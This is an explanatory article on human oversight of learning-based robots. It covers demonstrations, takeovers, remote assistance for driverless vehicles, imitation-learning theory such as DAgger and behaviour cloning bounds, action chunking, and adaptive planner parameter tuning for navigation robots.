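# Human Oversight of Learning-Based Robots: Teleoperation, Corrective Takeover and Fallback to Human Tuning

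## How learned robots fail and how people step in

Human oversight of learning-based robots means keeping people available to guide and correct robots that learn their behaviour from data. These robots include arms that handle household objects, wheeled machines that find their way through buildings, and driverless taxis and trucks. They tend to work well in situations that resemble their training and to fail, sometimes abruptly, in situations that do not. People help by showing the robot what to do, taking the controls, judging its attempts, adjusting its settings or advising it remotely. It is not yet clear how much of this work will remain as robots improve and companies run more of them, which matters for both cost and safety.

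### An arm that reaches for the wrong place

Suppose a robot arm has learned to pick up a packet of butter from recordings in which the butter always lay in roughly the same place. The butter then swaps places with another object, and the arm receives the same instruction as before. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested situations like this in simulation. The arm usually moved to the old place and closed its gripper there, although the object it was supposed to fetch was in plain view. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) removed a bottle of salad dressing from a similar scene, and the arm grasped at the air where the bottle normally stood.

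The arm moves there under the control of its policy, the learned function that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. Kadam and Parsa (2026) write the policy as $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$ in *Vision-Language-Action Models*. The observation $o_t$ contains the camera images at time $t$, the robot's readings of its own joints and a written instruction, and $A_t$ is a short sequence of future actions.

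The usual raw material for a policy is the demonstration, a recording of a person performing the task, most often by steering the robot. As data it is a sequence of pairs $(o_t, a_t)$: what the sensors registered, and what the person made the robot do at that moment. Behaviour cloning trains the policy to copy those pairs, with no further human input. In its simplest form, a computer adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make

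$$\sum_{(o,a)\in D}\ell\big(\pi_\theta(o),\,a\big)$$

as small as possible, where $D$ is the set of recorded pairs and $\ell$ measures how far the policy's action lies from the person's. Every term in the sum belongs to an observation that somebody recorded. If all the recordings have the butter on the right, no term penalises the policy for reaching right when the butter is on the left.

Demonstrations often leave gaps because an ordinary one shows only one arrangement of the objects. *MOVE* (2025) tries to overcome this limitation by building motion into the recordings. *DemoGen* (Xue, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the region where a policy works as roughly the union of the areas around the demonstrated placements. Those areas shrink as the task demands more precision, so covering the same table takes more recordings.

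Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it encounters. Situations far from the training data are called out-of-distribution. The shift can come from outside the robot, as when the butter moved. The robot can also cause a shift itself when a small mistake carries it into a position that no demonstrator visited, where further mistakes become more likely (compounding error).

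Reinforcement learning produces a policy without demonstrations. The robot tries actions, a reward function scores the outcome, and training makes high-scoring actions more probable. This can find behaviour that no person has shown. However, the survey *Interactive imitation learning for dexterous robotic manipulation* (2025) notes that trial and error on physical machines is expensive and sometimes dangerous. Distribution shift also remains a problem, since an arm may have practised only with the butter on the right and then encounter it on the left.

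The arms in the butter experiment ran vision-language-action models. To build one, developers take a large network pretrained on images and text from the web and train it further on robot data until it outputs actions. They hope that what the network learned about how butter looks will help it reach for butter. In one model that Zhang and colleagues examined, this worked only partly. The network's internal attention followed the object to its new position, but the arm still mostly went to the old one. They traced this to two routes by which the instruction influences the movement. One passes through the camera image and favours the object's current position, while the other bypasses the image and favours the position from training. On a familiar table, both routes lead to the same spot, so a person who watches the robot only there won't see the problem.

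### Five jobs for a person

Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, sort the signals people give a learning robot into demonstrations, corrections, evaluations and rankings. Evaluations and rankings both score behaviour, so these four signals cover three of the five human roles: demonstrating, correcting and scoring. The other two, retuning and giving remote advice, come from the separate tradition of keeping machines in service.

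A demonstrator has to be able to do the task through the robot, using a joystick, a virtual-reality headset or a hand on the arm itself. This requires a clear view of the scene and control of the robot throughout the task. The demonstrator doesn't have to respond to an emergency, and can choose when to begin and discard a bad take. Because no policy is running during a demonstration, it serves only to train the robot, not to correct one that is failing. Demonstrating is also tedious. Xue and colleagues observe that much of the effort goes into showing the arm how to cross empty space toward an object, while the difficult part is the brief stretch of contact.

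In a takeover, a person sees something going wrong while the policy is running and replaces its actions with their own. If the takeover is recorded, it can also be used to train the policy. Besides skill at the task, the person needs a sense of how this particular robot tends to fail, and must notice a failure before it becomes irreversible. They have plenty of time if an arm keeps missing a grasp, but almost none if it is letting go of a glass. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) distinguishes full interventions from lighter, relative corrections, in which the person indicates a direction, such as "further left", but not how far. Earlier research found that relative corrections take less mental effort than demonstrations.

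Scoring is the least demanding way for a person to teach a robot. The teacher watches an attempt and gives it a number or a thumbs-up, or says which of two attempts was better. Judging a folded shirt is easier than folding one with a robot's hands, so people without the skill to do the task that way can still judge it, often from video at their own pace. But a score gives the robot little information about what it should have done instead, so the robot must find out by further trial and error. Scores can also vary with the teacher's attention. Baraka and colleagues give the example of a powered exoskeleton whose wearer must rank two ways of walking and has little basis for choosing if both are uncomfortable. Because scores come after the attempt, they can improve later attempts but cannot prevent a failure in progress.

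Retuning applies mainly to robots that navigate. Many of them plan their paths with a conventional program whose planner parameters, such as top speed or clearance from obstacles, a person can change. In some designs a learned policy sets these parameters as the robot drives, but in an unfamiliar building a person may have to set them by hand again. This person needs to watch the robot move for a while and understand the program well enough to tell, for example, that the robot will not enter a doorway because the required clearance is too wide. Retuning takes minutes rather than seconds, with the robot standing still or moving slowly. A good setting helps for as long as the robot stays in that place, so its effect lasts longer than that of a takeover, but the policy does not improve unless somebody trains it on the new values.

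Of the people who step in, the remote adviser has the least direct control over the machine. When a driverless truck meets an unusual road closure, it stops or slows and sends a request, and a person looks at its camera images and suggests a way through. The advice mainly serves to get the truck moving again. Giving it takes judgement about traffic and knowledge of the local rules, but no steering skill. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, a letter from the trucking company Aurora to US Senator Edward Markey, Interiano (2026) states that a late or missing answer should not affect the truck's safety. If that holds, a slow answer makes the truck wait longer but does not cause a crash.

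### Rescue and training

When a person takes over from a failing robot, the robot can finish its task, but the takeover alone won't stop it from failing the same way again. Adding a recording of the takeover to the training data may prevent that. People will have to keep giving a fleet the same help in the same situations, however long it operates, unless training or other engineering work improves the system.

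Interactive imitation learning is a systematic way to train robots on the corrections people make when they step in. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) defines it as imitation learning in which people give feedback intermittently while the robot is working. Developers first train a policy on demonstrations. The robot then runs the policy under supervision, and a person corrects its errors. Developers add the corrections to the existing data, retrain the policy and repeat the cycle. The advantage over recording more demonstrations is that the new data come from situations the robot's own policy gets into, including those that a competent demonstrator would never enter.

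The survey *Interactive imitation learning for dexterous robotic manipulation* describes several ways to choose what to keep from each run. HG-DAgger, a method in which the person decides when to take over, trains only on the stretches that the person controlled, so the policy learns to recover from trouble but not to avoid it. Intervention Weighted Regression also keeps the robot's own stretches, but stores them separately and samples equally from both sets in training. Because takeovers are usually short, this gives each moment of human control more weight. Other methods use only the fact that the person stepped in, not what they did, and train the policy to make interventions rarer. This makes them tolerant of clumsy corrections, but they also discard whatever a skilled person demonstrated.

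In commercial service, it is harder for outsiders to tell whether remote help only rescues the robot or also trains it. Aurora records each remote session and reviews the recordings for product improvements, according to Interiano. That could mean anything from an engineer fixing a fault to a policy training on the advisers' answers, which would reduce future requests for help at very different rates.

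### Who decides when control changes hands

Under human-gated control, a person decides when to step in. This rule is simple and lets the person act on anything they notice, but someone has to watch the whole time. That is tolerable with one robot in a laboratory but soon becomes impractical with many. Under robot-gated control, the robot's software computes a warning signal at each moment and calls for a person when the signal crosses a threshold.

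*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) lists signals that earlier systems used, including estimated risk and the policy's uncertainty about its next action. Its own gate uses a separate model that estimates task progress from the camera images, and it calls a person if that estimate drops sharply or stops rising. The butter arm suggests why the choice of signal matters. A policy can head for the wrong place without registering any uncertainty, so a gate based on uncertainty would not call anyone. A gate based on progress at least has a chance to react once the gripper has closed on the wrong thing. With either kind of gate, a lower threshold for calling a person catches more failures but wastes more of that person's time on false alarms.

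Remote support for vehicles has the same division. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the robotaxi company's account of its own staff, describes agents who respond to requests from the car's software rather than monitoring cars continuously. This is robot-gated control, which depends on the software detecting that it needs help.

### Teleoperation and remote assistance

In the strict sense of teleoperation, a person, nearby or far away, directly controls a robot's movements. For road vehicles, this is remote driving. In remote assistance, a distant person gives advice or answers to a robot that keeps control of its own movements. The *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) uses "teleoperation" more broadly, to cover remote driving, remote assistance and remote monitoring. Because usage varies, the engineering standard SAE J3016 avoids the word. It defines remote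 driving as performing some or all of the driving task in real time, and remote assistance as event-driven information or advice that helps a driverless vehicle continue its trip.

*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes assisting from driving more sharply, by where the person's input enters the driving software. The software senses the surroundings, plans a path, and then controls the steering, throttle and brakes. A person whose input enters at the sensing or planning stage is assisting, while one whose input goes straight to the controllers or actuators is driving. The distinction doesn't depend on the equipment, so someone with a steering wheel and pedals could still be an assistant if the vehicle treats a turn of the wheel as an answer to a question, such as whether the dark patch ahead is an obstacle or a shadow.

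A remote driver has to watch continuously and react as any driver would, but over a delayed connection. An assistant can approve a manoeuvre and look away, as long as the vehicle stays within the conditions its designers built it for. However, if the assistant tells the vehicle that the way is clear, the vehicle may disregard an object it had correctly detected, and its collision avoidance then no longer protects against that object. Shi and colleagues hold that the assistant must keep watching in such cases.

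Companies have most of their remote staff advise the vehicle rather than control it. In its reply to the same senator, May Mobility states that its software must approve every suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it. However, one specialised Waymo team in the United States could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla lets its remote staff drive at up to 10 miles per hour, as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

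The safety engineer Philip Koopman rejects the distinction as the industry uses it. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the vehicle and its remote helper are acceptably safe together. The test of where the input enters is useful for identifying who is moving the wheels, which determines how quickly the person must react, but it doesn't identify whose judgement the outcome depended on. If a remote helper wrongly tells a vehicle that the road is clear and it proceeds, that mistake can do as much harm as a driving error.

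### When nobody answers

Sooner or later a request for help will go unanswered, because the staff are busy or the connection has failed. The simplest fallback is for the robot to stop. An arm on a workbench can usually do that safely, though if it has lifted something it may have to hold its pose under power to avoid dropping the load. It can then wait as long as necessary, losing only time.

A vehicle in traffic cannot stop safely just anywhere. If it cannot continue, it should reach a safe state called a minimal risk condition. Interiano gives pulling safely off the freeway as Aurora's example. How hard this is after the link drops depends on whether the remote person was assisting or driving. During remote assistance the software is still driving, but during remote driving the moving vehicle loses its driver and needs an automatic way to stop.

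The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points to a weakness in this fallback, which depends on the vehicle reaching a safe state without the guidance it requested. That is reasonable to expect when the problem is a closed road, but much less so when the vehicle has misread its surroundings, because the same sensors and software must then choose where to stop. Even a successful fallback leaves the trip unfinished, so it only postpones the human work.

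### Kinds of evidence

Whether robots need fewer people than before depends on how that need is measured. The intervention rate is how often a person acts for the robot, or the share of time or distance for which a person does so, and it is hard to interpret without its unit. For example, ten two-second takeovers in an hour fill the same share of time as one twenty-second takeover, but the count is ten times higher. The supervision ratio measures staffing, as the number of robots per operator on duty.

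Mathematical theory can establish how errors grow, and how far corrections can limit them, under stated assumptions about the robot and the teacher. Robot experiments show whether a method works, on actual machines or in simulation, for the tasks and places the researchers chose. Models of fleets calculate how many robots one person could serve given a rate of requests and a time to answer each, so their results are only as accurate as those two numbers. Operator studies test the person's role, often on a small scale. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, reviewed 195 papers on systems that combine human and robot control and found that 41 had fewer than two participants, while the median among studies with more than two was ten.

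Deployment figures come from real streets and warehouses, but the companies decide what to publish and how to count it. May Mobility declined to give its rate of remote sessions, saying such numbers are not comparable between companies. Incident reports can describe a single failure in detail, including the remote person's answer, but they don't show how many similar requests ended well.

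## Theory: what human corrections can fix

The arm that reached for the butter's old place went wrong from its first movement because somebody had rearranged the table. A cloned policy can also fail on an unchanged table through compounding error, in which one small mistake leads to more. Since 2010, theorists have worked out how severe compounding error can get, but they still disagree about whether human corrections are the only remedy.

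### How a copied policy drifts

Suppose a cloned policy performs a task of $T$ steps. At each step, it picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in situations the demonstrator visited, the only ones with recorded answers. The loss is 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, if mistakes did not affect later steps, the policy would make $T\varepsilon = 1$ mistake per run on average.

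Now assume the worst about after-effects. Once the robot has made one mistake, it is in unfamiliar territory and gets every remaining step wrong. A first mistake at step $t$ then spoils $T-t+1$ steps, and the chance that the first mistake falls on that step is at most $\varepsilon$. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2},$$

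which is 50.5 in the example. It grows with the square of $T$ because a longer task offers more chances for a first mistake and also more steps for that mistake to spoil.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the general result. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected cost of a whole run under policy $\pi$, and $\pi^*$ is the expert who gave the demonstrations, then

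$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon .$$

This is about twice the sum above because $\varepsilon$ here is an average over the run, and all of the error might occur at the first step. A policy that always gets step 1 wrong but would copy the other 99 perfectly has an average error of 1%, yet it may spoil the entire run. In the example, $T^2\varepsilon$ is 100. A 100-step run cannot contain more than 100 mistakes, so the theorem guarantees nothing at this error rate. To lower the bound to one mistake per run, the policy would have to err only once in 10,000 steps.

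In many tasks, errors do less damage. If mistakes occur independently at a rate of 1% per step and the robot never recovers from them, the expected number of wrong steps is about 37. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a later error can cancel an earlier one, and the formula for that case gives about 29. A 1% error rate measured along the demonstrator's path can therefore mean anything from one wrong step to a hundred. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, concludes that a low imitation error does not guarantee success when the robot runs by itself.

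### DAgger

The obvious remedy is interactive imitation learning. Ross and Bagnell proposed two forms of it. One trains a separate policy for every time step, which is impractical for long tasks, and the other switches at random among policies of uneven quality. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, needs only one policy. Ross and colleagues set it out as a loop:

1. Start with an empty dataset $D$ and any policy at all.
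2. Run the robot for $T$ steps, one or more times. The expert has the controls in the first round, and the current policy has them afterwards.
3. For every state $s$ that the robot reached, record the action the expert would have taken there, $\pi^*(s)$.
4. Add these pairs to $D$ and keep all the old ones.
5. Train a new policy on the whole of $D$ and go back to step 2.
6. After $N$ rounds, keep whichever policy does best in a validation test.

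The expert in step 3 can label actions without controlling the robot. If the policy is steering a vehicle towards the edge of a track, the expert marks "hard left" for each camera frame while the vehicle carries on. The dataset then includes positions near the edge and the steering needed to recover from them, neither of which would appear in a good driver's demonstrations. An optional setting lets the expert take some of the actions in later rounds as well, so that a poor early policy doesn't fill the dataset with useless states.

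How much the loop helps depends on how recoverable a mistake is. Ross and colleagues write $u$ for the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes every action after it. A missed grasp might cost a few steps, so $u$ is small. A dropped glass ruins the rest of the task no matter who has the controls, and if it happens early, $u$ is close to $T$. For a policy with error rate $\varepsilon$ in the states it reaches itself, they prove

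$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+u\,T\varepsilon .$$

The proof uses runs that the policy begins and the expert finishes. Letting the policy act for one more step changes the total loss only if the policy errs at that step. Such an error has probability $\varepsilon$ on average and adds at most $u$ to the loss. Going from an all-expert run to an all-policy run takes $T$ such changes, so the loss increases by at most $uT\varepsilon$.

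In the running example, the bound is 1 if $u = 1$ and 5 if $u = 5$. If $u = 100$, it is 100, the same as without corrections. But the bounds with and without corrections use different error rates. DAgger's policy has to do well in awkward states too, and if its error rate there is 3% instead of 1%, the bound for $u = 5$ rises to 15. The full guarantee is that, after enough rounds, some policy in the sequence comes within a constant of $uT\varepsilon_N$, where $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest error achievable by any single policy of the chosen type on all the states collected. Further rounds don't remove this error. A fleet that makes 1,000 runs a day with one expected mistake per run still makes about 1,000 mistakes a day, and someone may have to deal with them.

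The theorem requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. Ross and colleagues needed far fewer in a racing game, *Super Tux Kart*, where a human expert supplied the steering for a kart that could fall off its track. Each lap yielded about 1,000 labelled frames at five frames per second. Plain cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the expert's laps all looked alike. After 15 rounds, or about 50 minutes of labelled driving, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off.

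The DAgger experiments also included *Super Mario Bros.*, with a planning program as the expert. The player trained only on the expert's recordings often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so no recording showed how to get free. DAgger's player got stuck in the same places during training, but the expert labeled those situations with the action to take, and the player learned to get out.

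### When copying may be enough

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) argues that much of the advantage the two bounds suggested for interactive teaching on long tasks came from how theorists had analysed cloning. The paper keeps the plain method but trains the policy with the logarithmic loss. The policy gives a probability to every possible action, and the penalty for a recorded action $a$ in state $s$ is $\log\big(1/\pi(a\mid s)\big)$. Summed over a run, these penalties measure how improbable the policy makes the expert's whole sequence of actions, so training fits complete runs instead of isolated steps.

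Their argument follows $\rho$, the probability that the policy departs from the expert at any point in a run. Suppose the expert is deterministic, always doing the same thing in the same state. Until the first departure the policy and the expert pass through identical states, so $\rho$ is the same whichever of them has the controls. This removes the step from the expert's states to the policy's states, which is where the older analysis picked up its extra factor of $T$. If a whole run can earn a reward of at most $R$, a departure can lose at most $R$. With $n$ demonstrations and a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, the result is, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

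$$\text{expected loss}\;\le\;\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The length of the task does not appear in this bound. Ignoring constants, the number of demonstrations that guaranteed a 1% error per step under the older analysis now guarantees about a 1% chance of departing from the expert anywhere in the run. Even if a departure spoiled all 100 steps of a run, the expected cost would be about 1, the same as DAgger's bound with $u = 1$. Ross and Bagnell's theorem remains true for a given $\varepsilon$, but Foster and colleagues show that fewer demonstrations are needed to make $\varepsilon$ small.

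The result requires the set of candidate policies to include the expert's own, a condition called realizability. The same policy must also be used at every step, because with a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$. The total reward must stay fixed as tasks get longer. If each step adds its own reward, the loss grows in proportion to $T$, though still not to $T^2$. Learning is also slower if the expert doesn't always act the same way in the same situation, since the error may then shrink only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations.

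Under these conditions interaction has no general advantage. Foster and colleagues constructed a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate experts in which every method loses at least on the order of $T/n$, even if it can query the expert at will and mistakes are easy to recover from. They also trained a simulated walking figure for runs of different lengths and found that length did not affect its loss. But the expert was a trained network with the same architecture as the imitator, so realizability held by design, which no one can arrange when the expert is a person.

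The paper also describes cases where interaction does help, including one that closely resembles a takeover. In that case, the expert's first move is intricate, but the follow-up that repairs a bad first move is simple. Cloning has to learn the intricate move, while DAgger can get it wrong and learn the repair, which may take far fewer examples. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) develops this idea and concludes that interaction reduces what the learner's network must be able to represent, provided the learner also estimates the value of actions instead of only copying them. As the networks shrank, a method that combined interaction with value estimation did better than methods that used only one of them. By this reasoning, corrections matter most when the network is too limited to reproduce everything the expert does, regardless of how long the task is.

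### Robots that move by degrees

Foster and colleagues' argument counts any difference from the expert as a departure. That suits a game with a few buttons, but a robot arm's commands are continuous numbers. If the expert moves the hand 30.0 millimetres and the policy moves it 30.1, the policy has departed at the first step, $\rho$ is 1 and the bound is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows formally that a learner can get arbitrarily close to a smooth expert on average and still never match it exactly.

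For such robots it matters whether small deviations fade or grow. A system is stable, in the strong sense used here, if the effect of any push dies away exponentially. Consider a constructed family of problems that are stable both with and without the expert at the controls, and whose expert is smooth and deterministic. Suppose the learned policy is also simple, meaning that it is smooth, responds only to the current state, and is random only by a fixed amount of noise. For every method that learns such a policy from demonstrations alone, some problem in the family makes the error in use grow with the number of steps $T$ at least as $1.05^T$ times the demonstration error, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps that is a factor of about 130. If the system is unstable without the expert, the factor can be $2^T$ for any kind of policy, and an error of one thousandth then reaches the ceiling in about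 ten steps.

A one-dimensional sketch from the same paper shows the mechanism. Let $x$ be the robot's deviation from its path and $a$ its action, with

$$x_{t+1}=\pm\rho_0\,x_t+a_t,\qquad \rho_0>1,$$

where the learner does not know whether the sign is plus or minus. If the expert never leaves the path, every recording has $x = 0$ and the sign stays hidden. A smooth policy reacts to small deviations roughly as $a = kx$, which multiplies them at each step by $k+\rho_0$ or $k-\rho_0$. No choice of $k$ makes both smaller than 1 in size. With $\rho_0 = 1.05$ and $k = 0$, a deviation of one millimetre becomes about 13 centimetres in 100 steps. A single correction from a person at any $x$ other than zero would reveal the sign, and no number of perfect demonstrations will.

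When Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on their stable construction, the error when the policies were run rose during training while the validation error fell. A developer who tracked only the validation error would have thought the policy was improving. However, these are constructed worst cases. Foster and colleagues' walking figure also had continuous actions, but its performance did not worsen on longer runs. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning avoids the exponential growth in error if the demonstrations vary widely enough around the path. So a robot with continuous actions needs examples of recovery, but they don't have to come from a person correcting the robot's own mistakes.

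### Chunks of actions and deliberate noise

One popular remedy, action chunking, requires no extra work from the demonstrator. The policy predicts several actions from one observation, and the robot carries out some or all of them before it uses a new observation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) attributes the benefit to stability. In a stable system, a deviation fades on its own unless the policy keeps reacting to it wrongly. During a chunk the policy doesn't react to new observations, so the deviation has time to fade. The paper proves that, with long enough chunks, the policy's error when it runs the robot is at most a constant times its error on the demonstrations, however long the task.

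The guarantee requires the robot to be stable without the policy's feedback. Robot arms often nearly meet this condition, because the policy only sends target positions and a fast low-level controller moves the hand towards them. In a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking made the results much worse.

For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding noise to the demonstrations. A computer randomly perturbs the expert's commands so that the robot strays a little, while the recording keeps the action the expert intended in each state. An equal mix of these recordings and clean demonstrations gives a bound that grows only in proportion to $T$. On the running robot, the method did about as well as DAgger, using data from a single session held before any policy existed. Such a session would be much easier to organise than repeated rounds of supervision. However,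 the experts in these tests were trained policies, and Zhang and colleagues warn that uniform noise may not suit very dexterous robots. They also leave open how much repeated interaction would add.

Later measurements cast doubt on the stability explanation. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) injected small action errors at many points in twelve simulated manipulation tasks and measured whether they grew or shrank. States where the errors clearly shrank were rare. Growth was common among states with a clear result, and letting the policy replan after the error seldom made a growing error shrink.

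Chunking works all the same, and Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, looked for other reasons. They compared it with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation several steps old. An old observation contains less accumulated error, so in theory a delay limits compounding as well as a chunk does. They also tried picking the delay at random at each step, which combines the several predictions that a chunking policy has learned for the same moment. The success rates, in per cent, include these:

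| Simulated tasks | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (average of 90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero-90 a fixed delay was enough to match chunking, but Tool Hang required the mixture of delays. Lazzati and colleagues attribute this to the benefit of averaging over several predictors. The gain over single actions is large and requires no human time beyond the original demonstrations, but a quarter of the Tool Hang attempts still fail.

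### What the theorems leave out

DAgger's guarantee assumes an expert label for every state the robot visits. A person who takes over supplies labels only from that moment on, and the robot then follows the person's path instead of the policy's. The states just before the takeover, when the policy was heading into trouble, have no labels unless someone adds them later. Human-gated and robot-gated versions of DAgger leave this gap because labelling every state is laborious.

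The theorems also assume that each label was chosen for the state it is attached to, but people react late. If a robot runs at ten steps per second and its supervisor responds after half a second, the recorded action is a response to what the supervisor saw five steps earlier. Lazzati and colleagues found that even in ordinary demonstrations, the observation from ten steps earlier predicted a person's action better than the current one did. For example, people opening a drawer paused at the handle before pulling, and a policy given only the current frame cannot distinguish the start of the pause from its end. Labelling while the policy drives is harder still, because the person's steering has no effect on what they see.

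Supervisors also disagree with one another. If one steers left around a box and another steers right, a policy trained to minimise average squared error may head straight for the box. A policy that outputs probabilities can represent both choices, but the combined data from two consistent supervisors resembles data from one erratic expert. Foster and colleagues proved the slower rate of learning for that case.

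The bounds count demonstrations, rounds and steps, but not the time and resources each requires, so a method with a better bound can still take more of both. Twenty extra demonstrations recorded in an afternoon may take less effort than five rounds of DAgger if each round needs a retrained policy, a working robot and a supervisor on hand. Letting a half-trained policy make its own errors can also cause damage, which $u$ covers only if the cost function includes it.

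The bounds also assume that the robot will work in the same environment it was trained in. Once the butter has moved, the 1% error rate no longer describes even the first step. If the arm now errs on half its steps, DAgger's formula gives 50 wrong steps out of 100 even with $u = 1$. The robot needs new demonstrations or corrections to learn the new layout, because longer chunks or a different loss can't supply that information. These theorems don't establish how many it will need if its surroundings keep changing. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies imitation when the environment responds to actions differently in use than in training. Its method learns from data gathered in both environments, and its policy may stop partway, in which case a person may still have to finish the task.

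## Navigation experiments: returning to human tuning in new places

The theorems on human corrections assume that a robot keeps working where it trained, but mobile robots often have to work in other buildings. In 2020 and 2021, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, the US Army Research Laboratory and Sony AI tried to reduce the human work this causes. In their approach, Adaptive Planner Parameter Learning (APPL), the robot learns only the settings of a conventional navigation program. One version returns to settings a person chose earlier whenever it does not recognise its surroundings.

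### Why a planner needs retuning

The APPL experiments used the Dynamic Window Approach (DWA), a planner from 1997. DWA samples pairs of forward speed and turning rate and predicts the path each pair would produce. It scores each path on its distance from obstacles, fit with the overall route and progress towards the goal. The robot briefly drives at the speed and turning rate of the best-scoring path, and then DWA repeats the process.

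How well this works depends on settings that a person has to choose. *APPLI* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) started from default settings with which the robot tries 6 speeds and 20 turning rates, or 120 pairs. Many of those pairs are safe in an open hall, but there may be none that are safe in a gap only a few centimetres wider than the robot, so it turns on the spot or backs away even though a path exists. Trying more pairs might find the path, but it takes more of the onboard computer's limited time. Another setting, the inflation radius, determines how much padding is added around obstacles on the robot's map. With too little padding, the robot may clip a door frame.

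An expert usually finds workable parameter values by trial and error in each new place. In *APPL*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out that most users lack the knowledge to do this, and that one set of values may not suit every part of a building. Retuning for one difficult spot can also make the robot drive worse elsewhere.

### Learning the settings instead of the movements

Xiao and colleagues write the planner as a function $G$ that produces a velocity command $a$:

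$$a_t = G(x_t;\theta_t).$$

Here $x_t$ contains the sensor readings, the robot's own motion and the goal, and $\theta_t$ is the list of planner parameters. Most learned navigation systems replace $G$ with a neural network. APPL keeps $G$ and learns a parameter policy $\pi$, which looks at the situation and the previous settings and selects new ones:

$$\theta_t=\pi(x_t,\theta_{t-1}),\qquad \max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

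The reward $r_t$ is higher for fast, safe progress, and the factor $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. Training treats the planner as a black box, so the method can work with any planner that has adjustable settings.

The main argument for this design is that the robot has much less to learn. In the DWA experiments, the parameter policy controls eight numbers, and a few short recordings can be enough to fit them, whereas a policy that produces movements directly may need millions of training steps. An engineer can also understand what a top speed or a padding width does, which is not true of a network's weights. The planner still checks every command against the obstacles it can detect. In 2021, Xiao and colleagues added that navigation policies learned end to end, from sensor readings to commands, had either failed to beat conventional planners or had never been tested against them.

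However, the safety check depends on its settings. If the parameter policy reduces the padding to two centimetres, the planner hardly penalises a path that almost touches a wall. *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (2026), a survey, warns that poorly chosen settings can make a planner unsafe or overly cautious. Some faults lie outside the planner. *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Planner Parameter Tuning* (2025) notes that if the wheels don't follow the planned path accurately, new settings alone won't correct the error.

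### Demonstrations, takeovers, scores and simulation

The first method, APPLD, learns from a demonstration. A person steers the robot through the whole course, and an algorithm splits the recording at the points where the style of driving changes. Each piece becomes a context, such as open floor or a narrow corridor. For the recording $D_k$ of context $k$, an optimiser searches for the settings that make the planner drive most like the person:

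$$\theta_k=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{(x,a)\in D_k}\lVert a-G(x;\theta)\rVert^2,$$

with separate weights for speed and turning. This is behaviour cloning with a planner in place of the usual network. The search took about eight hours on a laptop. A classifier then learns to recognise the contexts from sensor readings, so that the robot can load the matching settings as it drives. In a maze, APPLD was faster than the default settings, faster than one set fitted to the entire demonstration, and even faster than the demonstrator.

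APPLI needs only takeovers. In a Type A takeover the robot is failing, for instance because it is stuck or about to hit something. In a Type B takeover it is merely driving badly, perhaps crawling across an open floor. Either way, the person first drives the robot back to where the trouble began and then records a short stretch of good driving. This supplies the examples that an ordinary takeover lacks, from just before the failure, though it takes extra time and is no use after a serious collision. Each takeover becomes a context with its own settings. Wang and colleagues used four, two of each type, and these are two of the results beside the default:

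| Settings | Top speed (m/s) | Speed and turning pairs tried | Padding (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 | 120 | 0.30 |
| Narrow passage (Type A) | 0.26 | 572 | 0.02 |
| Open floor (Type B) | 1.91 | 470 | 0.23 |

They then timed a small four-wheeled robot, a Clearpath Jackal, on the course where they had recorded the takeovers and on a second course. Each figure is the average of five runs in seconds, and a run in which the robot got stuck counted as 200 seconds:

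| Course | Default | Type A only | Types A and B | Full demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 134.0 | 77.4 | 70.6 | 78.0 |
| Second | 109.2 | 71.0 | 59.0 | 62.0 |

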